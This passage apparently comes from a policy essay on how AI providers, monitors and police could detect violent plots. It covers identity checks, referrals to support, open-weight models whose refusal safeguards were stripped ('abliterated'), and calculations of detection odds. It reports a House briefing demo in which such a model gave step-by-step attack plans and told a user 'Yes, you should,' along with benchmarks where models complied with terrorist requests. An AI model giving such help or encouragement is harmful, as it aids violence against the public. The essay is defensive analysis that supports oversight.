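Vetting is more effective against beginners than against trained people, because someone with a real laboratory job has a good chance of being approved. Trained people may also be the ones AI helps most. Companies would therefore still have to monitor approved users, and could reasonably ask them to accept more monitoring in return for access.

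Identity checks on every account would help companies catch people who return after a ban. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after the police had published a name, and a check might have linked it to the first. But checking every account would mean collecting identity documents from over a billion people to catch a small number. A company could instead ask for identification only when a new account resembles one that it banned for violence. Some people asked for identification would leave for another service, which is another reason for companies to share warnings.

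### Help that doesn't involve the police

If the only choices are a ban and a call to the police, reviewers will often choose the ban, because a police referral can have serious consequences. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. But a ban has little effect on the person's plans, as Tumbler Ridge showed. Dukić and colleagues argue that in the most serious cases a ban may only delay the harm, because the user can move to another model.

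Dukić and colleagues want companies to build something in between. Staff with expertise in mental health and violence prevention would advise on worrying conversations, and companies would be able to refer users to support when the danger does not seem imminent. For the most serious cases, the researchers propose a narrow legal threshold for telling the authorities, based on a credible and imminent risk. Like OpenAI's threshold, this one requires imminence, so it can exclude plots that are still months away, and referral to support would matter most for those.

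Such a path could also have a lower threshold, because mistakes would do less harm. If a company wrongly refers a novelist to the police, officers may turn up at the novelist's door, whereas the novelist can decline a conversation with a counsellor. A real plotter can decline too, so an offer of help can't replace a referral when the signs are strong.

The chatbot might do some of this itself. In the tests by Dukić and colleagues, Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations while recognising wider signs of radicalisation. They suggest small trials in which chatbots, under human supervision, help prevention services with early conversations or sorting cases. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is working with mental health and violence prevention experts on automated ways to intervene earlier.

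None of this is evidence that fewer people go on to commit violence. Support services also take time to respond. Dukić and colleagues note that Prevent, the British programme that tries to steer people away from terrorism, already has many cases and limited capacity. If someone who is referred has to wait two months for an appointment, the referral may be no better than a ban.

### Open-weight models without safeguards

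Each of those four proposals depends on a company that can see the conversation. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company can see it, and other people have often removed the model's safeguards before the user downloads it. Researchers call a model "abliterated" when somebody has disabled its ability to refuse.

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried such models at a closed-door briefing. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funds at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, ran the briefing with the House Homeland Security Committee. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026) describes a comparison from NCITE's research in which a model with its safeguards in place refused to plan an attack on a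 public celebration, while an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman said that one model had answered his question about a violent crime in under three seconds.

The model took three seconds to write an answer, which is a tiny part of the time an attack takes. The briefing was a demonstration, so nobody compared the answers with what a search engine would have found or checked whether the plans would work. GAO checked the plans in its own test, but that test used hosted models.

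NCITE repeated the demonstration for a wider group in September. According to NCITE (2026), no abliterated model existed in 2023 and more than 5,000 do now. People can download them free and run them on their own computers. Nobody can trace the conversation while a plot is under way, though police may find records if they seize the computer later. One congressional employee asked a model for an attack plan and then asked whether to go ahead. The response was, "Yes, you should." A plotter who uses a model like this therefore misses the discouragement that another model might have given.

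*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports results from a July benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley runs. Across all 27 models, around a third of responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Two of the models, whose safeguards other people had removed, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. In October the organisation said that three in five models had failed its test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

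The safeguards on ordinary models are therefore far from reliable, as GAO also found. When an attacker runs a model on a laptop, the loss of a provider who can see the requests hinders interception more than the loss of those safeguards. Even if a hosted model complies after refusing a hundred times, the provider has had a hundred warnings that a model on a laptop would not have given it.

How much this matters now depends on how many plotters use such models. On the invented numbers, defenders do better than before AI if more than about 37% of plotters choose a monitored hosted model. The House committee says extremists are increasingly turning to models without safeguards, but gives no count. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks with operational help from AI, involving at least 11 tools, but Hadley doesn't say how many of those tools ran without a provider.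 In the cases where the chatbot is known, attackers mostly used the big commercial services, perhaps because they already had them.

Hadley expects this to change, because a model stripped of its safeguards is cheap, easy to use and hard to detect, qualities that terrorists have tended to favour in technology. For now, though, removing safeguards can make a model perform worse, and the largest models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a test by British and American government institutes, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American systems reached 28.5. Anyone who wants to use a model of that size has to run it on rented or institutional computers, so complete privacy requires a smaller one.

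The companies that rent out those computers could therefore act as monitors. Hadley wants to place duties on them, on the websites that distribute models, and especially on the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. The last group could check who is using stripped models on a large scale. Such checks would help least against a lone attacker who needs only a small model at home, and companies in countries with lax rules could ignore them.

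Hadley also wants developers to try removing a model's safeguards before they release it and to publish the results, and knows of no major open-weight release where the developer has done this. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is very capable, the developer could limit or cancel the release. A speaker at a House hearing raised a case that such testing would not cover, in which a foreign adversary copies an American model, removes its safeguards and releases it (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

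Hadley is not arguing against open models, which let hospitals, governments and companies keep sensitive data on their own machines. That privacy also protects plotters, so it is hard to see how anyone could monitor them without monitoring legitimate users too.

Defenders can still detect an attack at its later steps. A bomb-maker who learned everything from a model on a laptop still has to buy ingredients, and a virus-maker usually has to order DNA. An attacker may need a helper, a place to practise or a way to reach the target, and relatives may notice a change. An intruder still has to enter the victim's network. When the planning is hidden, the chance of timely detection in the invented plot is 10%, and all of that chance comes from the third step.

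### A faster response or another monitor

Defenders can try to raise that 10% by adding monitors or by responding faster. The table shows the effect of each in the invented plot when an open-weight model hides the first two steps. Each monitor again has a 10% chance of detecting its step, independently of the others.

| What defenders change | Alarm in time |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the response takes seven days | 10% |
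| They add a second monitor at the third step | 19% |
| They add a second monitor at the fourth step | 10% |
| They respond in five days | 19% |
| They respond in one day | 27% |
| They respond in five days and add a second monitor at both steps | 34% |

Cutting the response time by two days helps as much as adding a second monitor at the third step, because alarms at the fourth step then come early enough to act on. Responding within a day brings the chance back to 27%, the same as without AI. A second monitor at the fourth step doesn't help until the response is faster. Defenders would therefore benefit from working out which existing alarms come too late before paying for new ones.

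A faster response is also useful no matter which model the attacker chose. But it can't help if nobody notices the attack, so adding a monitor makes more sense where nobody is watching, as with DNA sellers that don't screen orders.

New monitors can even slow the response. Suppose a police unit can deal with 100 reports a week and receives 90. A second monitor adds 20, so the backlog grows by ten reports a week. After 13 weeks, a new report waits about nine days before anyone opens it. The response itself takes another seven days, so an alarm at the third step of the invented plot comes slightly too late. Defenders are then worse off with two monitors than with one. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about AI incidents in general, that being able to receive reports "is not the same as having the capacity to act on them". It recommends building the two together.

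Several weak monitors can add up to a good one, but only if somebody compares their alarms. Suppose 100 people in a region of ten million are planning violence. An AI company, a seller and a school each deal with everyone in the region, and each flags 30% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else. If police follow up every alarm, they have to check 66 plotters and about 297,000 other people. If somebody joins the records and police follow up only people flagged by at least two monitors, they check 22 plotters and about 3,000 others. Two alarms are still far too weak a basis for an arrest, but they might be enough for a phone call or a visit.

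The joined list omits two-thirds of the plotters that at least one monitor flagged, so a single strong alarm should still be enough to act on. The example also assumes that false alarms are independent, but a chemistry student who writes thrillers could innocently set off all three monitors. Links between separate investigations or databases led to a full investigation in only three of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, perhaps because hardly anyone was in a position to make those links.

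Joining records is also intrusive, because it lets one office see what people asked a chatbot, what they bought and how they behaved at school. The office would see much less if it could search only for people a monitor had already flagged, though in this example that group would still include about 300,000 people.

Waiting for a second alarm also uses up time. In the invented plot, alarms at the second and third steps leave 16 days to respond. Alarms at the third and fourth steps leave six days, which is enough for a five-day response but not a seven-day one.
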